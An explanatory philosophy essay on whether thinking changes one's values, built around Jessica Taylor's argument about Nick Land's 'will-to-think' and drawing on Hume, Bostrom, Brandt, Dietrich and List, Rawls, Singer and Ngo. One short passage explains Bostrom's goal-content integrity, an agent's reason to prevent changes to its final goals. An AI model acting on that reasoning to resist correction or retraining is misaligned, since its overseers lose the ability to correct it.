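# Does thinking change one's values, and can values never thought about limit what a thinker cares about?

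## What is the argument about thinking and values?

People who think about what they value often end up valuing something different, or at least describing their values differently. Some philosophers hold that thinking only helps people find better ways to get what they already want. Others hold that it can also improve what they want, so someone who keeps thought from changing their values is left with worse values than they could have had. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2024), gave a short and strong version of the second position in *Book review* while discussing the philosopher Nick Land. She also claimed that values a person never thinks about can only concern things in the unthinking picture of the world on which those values are based.

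Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work, gives two examples of how thinking can change what someone wants. In the first, somebody wants revenge on the Capulet family but gives up the idea after a friend talks with them at length about how revenge affects civilisations over time. In the second, a man wants the law to forbid green shoes and sincerely believes he wants this out of the goodness of his heart. If he could read a printout of all the emotions involved, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind about the ban.

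A *value* (or *final value*) is something a person cares about for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. A person's *conception* of their values is what they believe or say those values are, and it can be mistaken. The opponent of green shoes had a false conception because he thought he was acting from benevolence when he was acting from bitterness. *Reflection* is deliberate thinking about what one values and why. A *thought-over* value is one that a person holds after reflection (Taylor writes "thought-upon"), and an *unthought* value is a value, drive or commitment that reflection neither formed nor revised. Some philosophers define what a person values, or what is good for them, as whatever they would want after better information and more reflection. This is called *idealisation*. Arbital lists more knowledge, more time to weigh moral arguments and better self-knowledge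 among the things it might add.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". An essay from Philosophy Press explains that the passions supply the ends of all our actions, and the practical role of reason is to work out how to reach them. Hume was rejecting a view he found among both philosophers and ordinary people, that passion and reason are in combat and people are virtuous only so far as they obey reason. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Reason is the Slave to the Passions* (2021) introduces this common view with the example of a delicious cake that a person knows to be very unhealthy. Most people would describe a fight between reason and desire, in which a person who refuses the cake acts rationally and a person who gives in does not.

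A follower of Hume can explain the revenge case without any change of value. Perhaps the would-be avenger cared all along about people living in peace, and gave up revenge as a means to that end only because they learned from the talk that it would wreck the peace.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a related separation for minds in general. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant agent could want only to count the grains of sand on a particular beach. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He leaves open whether some goals are irrational in a broader sense. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on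 a future Tuesday. That man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

Hume's view supports the thesis by answering the objection that enough intelligence would lead to certain beliefs, and that those beliefs would by themselves create certain motives. Bostrom notes that the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override any belief that motivates on its own, or high intelligence might never lead to such beliefs. He also allows some weak exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motives, since these take up memory, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

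### Two pills for Gandhi

Suppose someone offers Gandhi, who does not want people to die, a pill that will make him want to kill. If he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he foresees that he would then murder people, which is bad by his present values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made the same point about himself around 2006. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people not die.

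The reasoning applies to more than murder. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. It applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent revises its plans and subgoals as it learns. Even then there are exceptions, because an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion.

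Nick Land, a British philosopher, thought this pill was the wrong one to think about. His early writings, collected in *Fanged Noumena*, include radical rereadings of Heidegger, Nietzsche, Kant and Bataille. Technology billionaires and far-right thinkers have since taken up his vision of artificial intelligence, as d'Ancona recounts in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. In an essay on his blog Xenosystems, posts from which were later collected in a book of the same name, Land objects to people who treat intelligence as "an instrument, directed towards the realization of values that originate externally".

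In Land's version, the pill will "vastly enhance" Gandhi's cognitive capabilities. It may also lead him to revise what he wants, even radically, "in directions that cannot be anticipated". Gandhi cannot check the revision beforehand, because only someone who has taken the pill can think it through. Land calls the desire to take it the *will-to-think*, meaning the desire to think further even if one's present values may change as a result. For Land, the choice depends on whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He holds that any answer except "no" is "self-destructively contradictory".

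Gandhi refused the first pill because he could foresee murders. With Land's pill he foresees no particular bad result, only that he may come to judge results differently. The pill could also serve his present values, since a more intelligent Gandhi would presumably be better at keeping people alive. Bostrom lists both cognitive enhancement and goal-content integrity among the things that agents with very different final goals would have reason to want, but Land's pill offers the first at the risk of losing the second. This leaves open whether Gandhi would be reasonable to take it, but his predicament is more ordinary than it looks. Taylor granted that the pill is not very realistic, but said that thinking can have both of its effects, since it can make people smarter and it changes their values.

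### Taylor's argument in four steps

Taylor used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and she has gone on writing about how to align AI systems with human aims. She comes to her own argument straight after quoting a remark of Land's, that people who agree to think about whether to follow the will-to-think have settled the question by agreeing. Anyone who sits down to consider the matter has already begun to think. Her argument then takes up only a couple of sentences. Laid out in order, it runs:

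1. Thinking generally changes a person's conception of their own values.
2. Thought-over values are better than unthought values.
3. The main way out is to claim stable values, which do not change when one thinks.
4. The scope of such values can extend no further than the unthought representation beneath them.

In the last step, a *representation* is the set of features by which a mind, or a part of it, tells one situation from another. The *scope* of a value is the range of situations between which it can affect a preference. A shopper who judges melons by weight alone has no basis for preferring a ripe melon to an unripe one of the same weight. Taylor illustrates the step by asking which arrangement of stars into "computronium" (hypothetical matter organised to compute as efficiently as possible) a rabbit would prefer. She evidently expects the reader to find no answer.

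Taylor states no conclusion in the passage, but the rest of her review supplies one. She argues against the idea that people already have definite values about the actual universe and that thinking exists to serve them. In her view, people start with something more like raw material for values, which comes to apply to the actual universe only as thinking elaborates and modifies it. She says that people can form coherent preferences about things foreign to their *ontology*, their account of what kinds of things exist, only through the will-to-think. The four steps therefore leave anyone who resists with a choice. They can let thinking revise their values, and end up with better ones, or they can keep values that thinking cannot change, which will not apply to most of what exists.

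She limits the argument to humans and exempts "hypothetical VNM superintelligences". The letters stand for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked out the theory behind what one may call an *ideally rational agent*. Such an agent has consistent probabilities and a fixed *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. It always picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

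EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*)

The sum runs over the ways *w* the world might be. P(*w*) is the probability of *w*, and U(*a*, *w*) is the number assigned to the outcome of doing *a* if the world is *w*.

Suppose the would-be avenger were an agent of this kind. Revenge that ends the matter has a utility of 10, revenge that starts a long feud has −40, and leaving the Capulets alone has 0. If the agent thinks a feud has a probability of 0.1, the expected utility of revenge is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, and the agent takes revenge. After the long talk, the agent raises the probability to 0.5. The expected utility of revenge is now 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, and the agent leaves the Capulets alone. Its behaviour has reversed, but its utility function has not changed. Taylor finds it hard to rule out that agents could keep fact and value apart in this way. Such agents would already have thought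 a great deal, and a bit more reflection would not much change what they do. Her argument concerns creatures who have no such utility function.

### What each step requires

In the first step, Taylor claims only that a person's *conception* of their values generally changes, so the man with the printout counts as an instance even if the bitterness was there all along. "Generally" also leaves room for people who think hard and change nothing. A reader of the review mentioned people who study the foundations of ethics, conclude that there are no moral facts, and decide to keep the values they have. But Gandhi fears that he will stop caring whether people die, and a change of conception would not worry him very much. The step bears on his fear only if the values themselves change along with the conception, or if the conception influences what people do so strongly that losing it amounts to losing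 the value.

The second step shifts from conceptions of values to values themselves. Taylor says that thought-over values are better "obviously (to me at least)", and she offers no argument at that point. Later in the review she says more bluntly that an unreflective person's current conception of their values is "garbage" and that it would be stupid to freeze it as the goal of anything powerful, but this is again about conceptions. To hold for values, the step requires a standard for judging which values are better. A large change will tend to look like a loss if judged by the values a person had before thinking, and like an improvement if judged by the values they have afterwards. The step also requires some account of what counts as thinking, since people can brood or rationalise for years. Taylor passes on a separate point from Land, that if some people think and others refuse to, one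 can ask "Who's going to win?" The answer would show which values last, but it would take another premise to conclude that those values are better.

Taylor says only that there seem to be "few" alternatives to claiming stable values, not that there are none. Someone could reject either of the first two steps, or accept both and still decline to think because thinking takes too much time or effort. The third step therefore requires that these other replies be weak. It also depends on what "stable" means. A value might be stable because thinking never reaches it, as with a reflex of disgust, or because its owner has examined it many times and kept it, as some people have done with their opposition to cruelty. Neither value changes upon thinking, but only the disgust is clearly a value its owner has never thought about.

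Taylor seems to have the reflex-like kind in mind. She considers the suggestion that one should ignore what people say about their values and look instead for machinery in the brain that roughly maximises something, which might stay fairly constant while the verbal reports shift. She replies that such machinery could hardly have preferences about things that it takes thought to represent. The fourth step therefore requires that a value work only through some representation, and that the representation under a stable value remain unthought, so that the value cannot use the richer representations in the parts of the mind that do think. If the conclusion is to cover the whole person rather than a single drive, the person must also have no other values that extend to more things.

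In Taylor's fourth step, unthought values bound a thinker only by limiting what the thinker can care about, which is different from restraining what the thinker will do. A value can restrain action even if it distinguishes very few things. A horror of blood separates bloody scenes from bloodless ones and not much else, yet it can stop someone from ever becoming a surgeon, whatever they have concluded about the worth of surgeons. The reverse also happens, since someone whose values don't distinguish between two arrangements of the stars is free, as far as those values go, to bring about either. Taylor's argument therefore doesn't imply that unthought values have little effect on conduct, and Gandhi's refusal of the first pill depends entirely on the effect that his horror of killing has on what he will do.

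## How can thinking change what a person values?

Whether thinking can change values themselves, as Gandhi fears, depends partly on how it would do so. In the simplest case, thinking corrects a mistake that a desire rests on. People also come to care about facts they have known for years, decide what a vague aim means in practice, and give up one value because it clashes with another.

### Correcting a false belief

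Hume denied that reason could oppose a passion, but he allowed that it could get rid of one. On his account, a passion such as anger describes the world no more than a man's thirst or height does, so it cannot be true or false. But the judgments that come with a passion can be false. Hume concedes that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not achieve their end. His example is someone who wants a fruit because they expect it to taste excellent, and who stops wanting it once they are convinced that it does not.

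The person in this example still likes excellent fruit and has only learned that this particular fruit would not satisfy that liking, so a follower of Hume can treat the case like the would-be avenger's. Hume also says that once people see the mistake, their passions yield "without any opposition". This seems too optimistic, because plenty of people know that the spider in the bath is harmless and are still afraid of it.

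In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt set out a method for stubborn desires of this kind, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". He thought that people pick up many desires by association and that these can outlive whatever first caused them. His method is to confront the desire with the facts repeatedly. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that the patient may draw on the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic, and must vividly picture every item that stands to have a specific effect on their desires. Brandt calls this reflection value-free, since nobody tells the patient that a desire is bad. He counts a desire that survives the treatment as rational, and defines "good" as whatever it is rational to desire.

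Suppose a woman's parents punished her for playing, and as an adult she dislikes leisure. She no longer expects punishment, and would avoid leisure even if it had no bad consequences. Whenever the dislike comes up, she reminds herself that it began with two particular people, that they no longer control how she spends her evenings, and that most people who rest come to no harm. After enough repetitions, the association may weaken and the dislike may go. If it does, she has lost an aversion she had for its own sake, unlike the person with the fruit, and she did not drop it to serve a deeper aim. She took the facts and the rules of logic as fixed throughout, but she did not have to judge the dislike by any of her other desires. This is an odd kind of thinking because it changes her through repetition, much as practice does, without her ever inferring that she should stop disliking leisure.

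Going over the facts repeatedly may also fail to weaken a desire. Someone who craves wealth because of a poor childhood can dwell on that childhood and end up prouder of their money than before. Brandt's critics had the opposite worry. They argued that one can imagine almost any conditioned desire fading under enough repetition, so almost all such desires would count as irrational. Brandt answered that a desire is irrational only so far as the repetition "would actually diminish it". According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, this answer fails because "would" still refers to an imagined case. That objection seems too quick. The claim that a lump of sugar would dissolve in tea is stronger than the claim that one can imagine it dissolving, and it can be true even if nobody ever drops the sugar in. But Brandt's answer does make the outcome depend on each patient's psychology,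 so two people could go over the same facts with equal care and end up wanting different things.

### Facts that start to count

People can know a fact for a long time before it affects what they want. Hume noticed that someone may acknowledge that an object is valuable and still feel little desire for it until an orator excites their imagination. The usual theory of rational choice doesn't allow for this, because only preferences over actions can change in it, as they did for the would-be avenger with a utility function.

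Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from*, proposed a model in which preferences over outcomes can change too. At any time, only some properties of the alternatives motivate the agent. The agent's preferences depend on these properties and on a fixed *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties. Of two alternatives, the agent prefers the one whose motivating properties form the higher-ranked combination. A preference can therefore reverse when a property starts or stops motivating the agent.

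Dietrich and List derive this picture from two axioms:

1. If *x* and *y* have exactly the same properties in *M*, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. If new properties enter *M*, but neither *x* nor *y* has any of them, the agent's preference between *x* and *y* does not change.

They prove that an agent satisfies both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation yields the agent's preferences in every motivational state. The proof assumes that if two sets of properties could each motivate the agent, the properties they share could also motivate the agent on their own.

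In the simplest version, which Dietrich and List (2013) describe in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, every property *R* has a numerical weight *w*(*R*), and an alternative's score is the sum of the weights of its motivating properties:

score of *x* = Σ *w*(*R*), for every *R* in *M* that is true of *x*

Suppose a man choosing dinner at a restaurant gives good taste a weight of +3, cheapness +1, and the death of an animal −5. Steak is tasty but requires a death, while lentils are cheap. The restaurant also serves an expensive mushroom steak that tastes as good as real steak.

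| Dish | Its properties | Score when taste and cheapness count | Score when the death counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | tasty, requires a death | 3 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Lentils | cheap | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom steak | tasty | 3 | 3 |

While only taste and cheapness motivate him, the man prefers steak (value 3) to lentils (value 1). Once the animal's death also motivates him, the value of steak falls to −2 and he prefers the lentils. He has learned nothing new, since he already knew that steak comes from a dead animal. The axioms require him to be indifferent at first between the steak and the mushroom steak, because they differ only in a property that does not yet motivate him. They also require him to prefer the mushroom steak to lentils both before and after the change, because neither involves a death.

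The weights in this example stay fixed. The arithmetic is the same whether the −5 was an old value he had been ignoring or one he acquired when the death began to count. Even after the death begins to count, his choice might not change, because lentils win only if the death's weight is below −2. With a weight of −1, steak would score 2 and he would keep ordering it.

The model needs only a ranking of combinations, so weights do not always have to add up like this. It fits the example of the sweet but unhealthy cake well, though that example seemed to set reason against desire. Someone who notices only sweetness chooses the sweet cake. If health starts to matter to them too, and they rank a healthy cake above one that is only sweet, they choose the healthy one.

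Dietrich and List doubt that new information can always explain changes like the diner's, as an economist who wants preferences to stay fixed might claim. On that account, "steak" was a gamble over many more detailed outcomes, and the diner has revised their probabilities. But he would already have had to assign some probability to every outcome that later mattered, so he could never have been unaware of one. Information also tends to rule possibilities out for good, so it can't easily explain why people switch back and forth. A man might order lentils in the week after visiting a slaughterhouse and steak again two months later, having forgotten nothing he saw. People also sometimes guard against a change of preference they foresee. A man struggling with alcohol may stay out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, the tempting properties of wine will become salient to him and reverse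 his preference.

The bar example also shows that thinking is only one of the things that can alter *M*. Walking through a door can do it, and so can an illness. Dietrich and List mention a person who used to care whether food was rich but, after suffering from gallstones, cares only whether it is healthy. Thinking can alter *M* only if the relevant property is available to thought in some way, and Dietrich and List leave open what this takes. At the least, the agent must be able to tell which alternatives have the property. Nobody can tell which policies would leave the world with an even number of grains of sand, so nobody chooses a policy for that reason. Being able to tell the alternatives apart may not be enough. A politician can know in the abstract that invading an oil-producing country leads to war and still not care, because they have no sense of what war is like. Hearing a survivor's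 story might give them that sense. Alternatively, the politician may understand what war is like but be thinking about the price of oil instead.

Dietrich and List add that people can control some of this by asking themselves which considerations ought to count. They imagine a businessman who survives a plane crash and consciously comes to prefer a life of charity to a life of making money. But one consideration can also crowd out another. Someone who attends closely to what an action pays may stop considering the good it does to others, as the sociologist Richard Titmuss suggested when he compared voluntary blood donors in Britain with paid ones in the United States. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can also alter the weighing relation. If it can, thinking would change people's values in more ways than their model describes, but they don't explain how this would happen.

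In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property motivating. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue. A model in which only the colour of the cup motivates this person would predict the same choice. One could stipulate that the motivating properties are the agent's reasons, but then the model cannot explain what a reason is, and it becomes unclear what attention has to do with it. The objection is fair, though in practice a person's other choices can often show which property motivates them. If the diner is still happy to eat the mushroom steak, for example, that would suggest he has begun to care about the death and has not merely gone off rich food.

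Schwarz also points out that people often cite reasons that they do not care about in themselves. They carry an umbrella because it is raining, but they care about staying dry. The rain matters to them only because it makes the umbrella useful for that, so a discovery about the rain changes their minds just as Hume's discovery about the fruit does.

A further worry is that the model could explain any change. Dietrich and List discuss a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. He then begins to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, grows more sophisticated about food as a result, and now prefers the organic restaurant. Neither restaurant serves wine, so he seems to violate the second axiom. They reply that the sophistication of the food has started to motivate him too. That is plausible, but someone determined to save the axiom could always find an extra property like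 this. The model rules out more when it comes with a hypothesis made in advance. For example, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, that person can never sort dinners into more than eight (2³) levels of preference.

### Making a vague end specific

Someone may know all the relevant facts, and weigh each properly, but still not know what they want because the want itself is vague. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means and not about ends, which seems to imply that they can only wait for the want to become clearer. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in his 1962 paper "Deliberation Is of Ends." David Wiggins, writing in the 1970s, thought Aristotle's remark allowed for deliberation about what an end consists in, as well as how to bring it about.

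Wiggins was thinking of desires such as wanting an interesting holiday. A person who has only this desire can't yet look up trains, because they don't know what would count as interesting. So they try out descriptions of the holiday they want. Two weeks of walking in the Alps would be strenuous and beautiful, but they notice that they keep imagining the villages rather than the paths. Perhaps they want to see how people live somewhere unfamiliar. They find that this description fits, and only then start looking for a place and a way to get there.

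Henry Richardson gave a more exact account of this in the 1990s. To *specify* an end is to add detail about what is to be done, how, when, or for whom, so that anything that meets the new description also meets the old one. Suppose a woman wants to be a good friend and has never asked whether that includes telling friends unwelcome truths. A friend gives her the manuscript of a dull novel. Her end gives her no reason to choose between praise and candour, because she has thought of good friends as doing either. After some thought, she decides that a good friend is candid about things the other person has worked hard on. She now has a new reason to be candid, and she may come to care about candour between friends for its own sake, even in other people's friendships.

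She still wants to be a good friend, so her original end stays fixed, at least in outline. Everything she now counts as good friendship would have counted before, but flattery no longer does. Her end has become narrower, and she now distinguishes between situations she used to treat alike. A follower of Hume could say that she has merely found out which kind of friendship satisfies a desire she had all along. That may be right in some cases, but the deeper desire is often as vague as the end it was meant to explain. If the holidaymaker "really" wanted enjoyment, they would still have to decide what sort of enjoyment a holiday should offer.

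The difficulty with specification is that a vague end can usually be made specific in more than one way. Another woman might decide that a good friend protects people's confidence, and start to value tact. Nothing in the wish to be a good friend shows that either woman is mistaken. Richardson proposed judging a specification by how well it fits the person's other ends and commitments. This gives the person more to reason from, but it may help little if their other ends are equally vague. They may also find every specification they can think of unattractive, and lose interest in the original end.

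### Making values consistent

Richardson draws on John Rawls when he appeals to how well a person's ends fit together. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described a method called *reflective equilibrium*. It begins with considered judgments, which a person makes calmly and with confidence, such as that religious intolerance is unjust. The person then looks for principles that would account for these judgments. Usually no principle fits all of them, so the person alters the principle or gives up a judgment, going back and forth until the two agree. Judgments about intolerance or racial discrimination serve as provisional fixed points. Rawls did not exempt any judgment or principle from revision in advance, so little stays fixed except the requirement that they fit together.

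Peter Singer thought that this sort of pressure tends to widen the range of beings people care about. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981) he compared reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps on may not know where it ends. He argued that people evolved to care about their relatives and those who return favours, but they also live in groups and have to justify their conduct to the other members. "It benefits me" will not persuade anyone else, so they look for reasons that everyone in the group could accept, and begin to count the others' interests as they count their own. Eventually somebody asks why the reasoning should stop at the edge of the group. If no difference between insiders and outsiders justifies the boundary, consistency requires them to extend their concern to other peoples and, Singer argues, eventually to animals.

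Taylor makes a similar but more general point. She thinks that people who think more notice more symmetries among the things they value and tend to adjust their values to respect them. Parfit's man, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, is an extreme case. He already knows all about the calendar, but if he asks himself what sets Tuesday apart and finds only its name, he may start to care about pain on Tuesdays. Taylor finds it hard to describe such adjustments as the effect of new evidence on an unchanging set of values.

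A symmetry between two cases does not by itself determine which value should change. The man could treat the two days alike by ceasing to care about pain on Wednesdays. A person who treats neighbours better than strangers, and can see no reason for it, could become kinder to strangers or colder to neighbours. Singer's escalator leads to wider concern only because people are unwilling to give up the concern they already have. Someone can also resist widening their concern by finding a difference between insiders and outsiders that seems to them to matter, such as shared history, or by denying that special concern for one's own children needs any justification that strangers would accept. Many people who have thought about the matter at length give this last reply, so it is hard to dismiss as a mere failure to think.

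Richard Ngo, who writes about how humans and AI systems might acquire goals, describes a process he calls *value systematisation*. An agent starts with many particular values and comes to see them as special cases of something simpler and broader, which it then values for its own sake. He compares this to progress in science. Before Darwin, people had a loose idea, tied to ideas about God's design, that animals were well fitted to their surroundings. Darwin's theory explained what was right in this idea but also changed what people meant by fitness.

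Moral rules can be loose in the same way. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many people think it right to pull a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to push someone in front of the trolley to stop it. They may also think it makes no moral difference whether one kills with a lever or with one's hands. Each judgment is attractive, but the three are hard to hold together. Someone who decides that the number of lives saved is what counts can explain the first judgment but must give up the second, while someone who decides never to kill must give up the first.

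Ngo describes a trade-off. People can go on caring about the particular things they started with, but their values will then be less coherent and will give no clear answer in many cases. Or they can make their values simpler and more coherent, but the particular things they care about may change a great deal. People whose rules conflict still act after hesitating, perhaps because they treat each rule as a utility function and add the two. But adding does not remove the vagueness, because the rules "save lives" and "do not kill" do not determine which numbers to add. In the trolley problem, if saving the five is worth 4 and killing the one is worth −3, the total is 1 and they pull the lever. If the killing is worth −5 instead, the total is −1 and they do not.

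Systematisation can still stall. A person may deal with each conflict by making an exception, as strong chess players do with the rules about what each piece is worth, and get steadily better at judging cases without finding a simple principle. Or the broader aim may remain only a means. Someone who loves two friends and learns how much their lives depend on the economy has a reason to want the whole economy to do well, but need not come to care about everyone in it. If the friends moved abroad, that person might lose interest in the economy. Ngo grants that an agent who already understood the world perfectly could keep the broader aim as a mere means. He expects something different from humans because their picture of the world keeps changing, which leaves their particular values unclear in more and more cases. But someone who would rather live with unclear cases than stop loving two particular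 people has not obviously made a mistake in reasoning.

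## Does thinking change the values themselves or only one's view of them?

A follower of Hume could say that thinking did not change the person's values in almost any of the cases so far. The woman who settled on candour, they could say, merely found out what she had wanted from friendship all along. On this *discovery reading*, a person's values are fixed before they start to think, perhaps in parts of the mind they can't observe, and thinking improves their beliefs about those values. On the *change reading*, the woman started with only a vague wish and some habits, and thinking turned them into a value she did not have before.

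The readings differ over what would have happened if she had thought about friendship differently. If she valued candour from the start, a clever argument for tact might have misled her for a while, but enough further thought should have corrected the mistake, whichever argument she heard first. She should also have shown some sign of the value earlier, such as unease when she flattered a friend. If thinking produced the value, which value she came to hold could have depended on the order in which she heard the arguments, and she would not have been mistaken if she had settled on tact.

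The two readings also differ over changes that people can see coming. Suppose a student knows that nearly everyone who takes a certain ethics course ends up convinced that they care about farm animals. If the course helps people discover what they value, and she trusts it to, she should already believe that she probably cares about farm animals. Say she gives a 90% chance to finishing the course 95% sure that she cares, and a 10% chance to finishing it only 20% sure. Then she should be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5% sure today, since she has no reason to wait for evidence when she already expects what it will show. If the course instead changes what people value, she can expect the same result and still truthfully say that she doesn't care about farm animals yet.

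Taylor's first step, about people's conceptions of their values, is true on both readings. On the discovery reading, though, Gandhi has little to fear from it, because thinking could not take away his horror of killing if he really has one. Her second step, that thought-over values are better, is also easy to accept on this reading, because it means only that an accurate view of one's values is better than an inaccurate one. On the change reading, Gandhi could lose that horror, but it is much harder to say why his new values would be better, because there was no earlier fact for them to match. If the argument sounds both safe and important, that may be because it combines the safety of the discovery reading with the importance of the change reading.

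### What choices can show

Taylor argues that watching what people do before and after they think may not settle whether their values changed or only their view of them. Her reason is that a choice depends on beliefs and values together, and an observer can often explain the same choice by putting more weight on either. She calls this *belief/value duality*.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to visit her father or phone him. She thinks he is equally likely to be lonely or content. A visit is worth 4 to her if he is lonely and 0 if he is content, since he would then rather be left alone. A phone call is worth 1 if he is lonely and 2 if he is content. The visit has an expected utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 and the phone call has ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, so she visits.

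A second description also fits what she does. In this one, she thinks her father is twice as likely to be lonely as content, so the probabilities are ⅔ and ⅓, but everything that happens if he is lonely matters half as much to her as in the first description. The visit scores ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 0 = 4/3, and the phone call scores ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ × 2 = 1. The visit still scores a third more than the call, so she still visits.

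Suppose also that she used to phone, and began to visit only after thinking about her father for a long time. Here are two accounts of what the thinking did:

| | Chance he is lonely | Visit: worth if lonely / content | Call: worth if lonely / content | Visit scores | Call scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before thinking | ½ | 2 / 0 | ½ / 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| After, if her belief changed | ⅔ | 2 / 0 | ½ / 2 | 4/3 | 1 |
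| After, if her values changed | ½ | 4 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

We cannot tell from her visits whether she realised that he was probably lonely or came to care twice as much about how things go if he is lonely.

The numbers are not special. For each way *w* the world might be, pick any positive number *f*(*w*). Multiply the probability of *w* by *f*(*w*), divide every utility in *w* by *f*(*w*), and rescale the probabilities by their total *Z* so that they again add up to 1. The *f*(*w*) cancels:

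P′(*w*) × U′(*a*, *w*) = [P(*w*) × *f*(*w*) ÷ *Z*] × [U(*a*, *w*) ÷ *f*(*w*)] = P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*) ÷ *Z*

Every action's score shrinks or grows by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. In the daughter's case, *f* is 2 if her father is lonely and 1 if he is content, and *Z* is 1.5.

Giving her more evidence doesn't help either. Suppose a neighbour reports that her father has stopped going out, which is twice as likely if he is lonely as if he isn't. Her probability that he is lonely rises from ½ to ⅔ in one description and from ⅔ to ⅘ in the other. In both, the visit now scores twice as much as the call. Financial analysts rely on the same equivalence when they price options. They can leave out investors' dislike of risk and still get the same prices by using "risk-neutral" probabilities, which make losses look more likely than they are.

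Although Taylor writes the new utility as if it depended on the outcome alone, she obtains it by dividing by a number that varies with the world. So the trick works only if utility can depend on the world as well as the outcome, or if the description of each outcome includes the world in which it happens. Suppose £10 is worth the same to the daughter whether her father is lonely or content. Then her choice between a bet that pays £10 if he is lonely and one that pays £10 if he is content would reveal what she believes. She would choose the first if she thinks he is probably lonely, and would not mind which she got if she thinks the two equally likely.

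But no bet can establish that the money is worth the same to her in both cases. Suppose an observer thinks that £10 is worth only half as much to her when her father is lonely. The observer will say that she puts the chance of loneliness at ⅔, and will also predict that she doesn't mind which bet she gets, because ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ × 1. The philosopher Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows that the new probabilities may have almost nothing in common with the old ones, so long as they do not drop to zero for anything the agent had thought possible. An observer could even describe the daughter as 99% sure that her father is content, and as caring enormously about the remaining 1%.

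Whether it follows that there is no fact of the matter depends on what beliefs are. Those Elliott calls *constructivists* think that probabilities are only a way to describe a pattern of preferences, so for them all these descriptions of the daughter are equivalent. *Realists* think that degrees of belief exist in the mind in their own right and help to cause preferences. On the version of realism that Elliott finds most plausible, some descriptions are equivalent. Multiplying every probability by ten, for example, is like changing from one temperature scale to another. But a daughter who believes more and cares less has a different psychology from one who believes less and cares more.

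Realism seems the better view here, because an observer can study more than the daughter's choices. The observer can ask her how likely it is that her father is lonely, or notice how surprised she looks when he opens the door in a good mood. Over many weekends, the observer can also check how often he is lonely when she feels as she does today. This evidence is not decisive, but duality gives no reason to ignore it. Taylor herself ranks the argument from duality below her argument about the limits on what real agents can compute.

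Duality does cause a different problem for the discovery reading. Taylor points out that one could model every agent as maximising the same quantity U, with agents differing only in their beliefs about what U requires. On this model, Gandhi and a murderer have the same values, and one of them is mistaken about what U requires. Anyone can redescribe any change of values as a discovery in this way, so a defender of the discovery reading has to identify something in the particular person that was there before the thinking and that the thinking got right. In the green shoes example, this was the man's bitterness, which was there before the printout showed it.

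People's own reports may not help much in telling whether their values have changed or only their view of them. Taylor notes that someone who says they help others for ultimately selfish reasons can switch to saying they look after themselves for ultimately altruistic reasons, while behaving much as before. Most of what people do, such as earning money, staying healthy and keeping friends, would serve either aim.

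### When beliefs and values come apart cleanly

For the ideally rational agents whom Taylor exempts from her argument, thinking changes their probabilities but not their values, as it did for the avenger with a utility function. If the designers of such an agent stored its probabilities and its utility function separately, they could see which was which by inspecting it, even though nobody could tell from its choices alone.

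*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, divides intelligence into skill at predicting the world and skill at steering it towards some result. Two minds that are extremely good at prediction will probably make similar predictions, because there is one reality to check them against. They will often steer towards different results, even if both are extremely good at steering, because there is no similar check on goals. If people work this way, thinking more will bring their beliefs closer together but leave their values unchanged.

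Taylor doubts that the ideally rational agent is a good model of anyone who has yet to do most of their thinking. An agent unsure about only 30 yes-or-no questions faces 2³⁰ possible combinations of answers, more than a billion. Strictly, it should assign a probability to each combination and a utility to each action under each combination. No human does anything like this. Taylor infers that agents of modest intelligence have beliefs and values far from the ideal, and that they can approach it only by becoming more intelligent. If so, at least the orderliness of an agent's values depends on how well it can think, so intelligence and values are not independent.

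She expects intelligent agents to approach the ideal because of *money pumps*. Suppose a man prefers Rome to Oslo, Oslo to Lisbon, and Lisbon to Rome. If he holds a ticket to Rome, a travel agent can charge him a pound to swap it for Lisbon, another to swap Lisbon for Oslo, and a third to swap Oslo for Rome. He then has the ticket he started with and has lost three pounds. A clever man would presumably notice this and change his preferences so that they no longer form a cycle.

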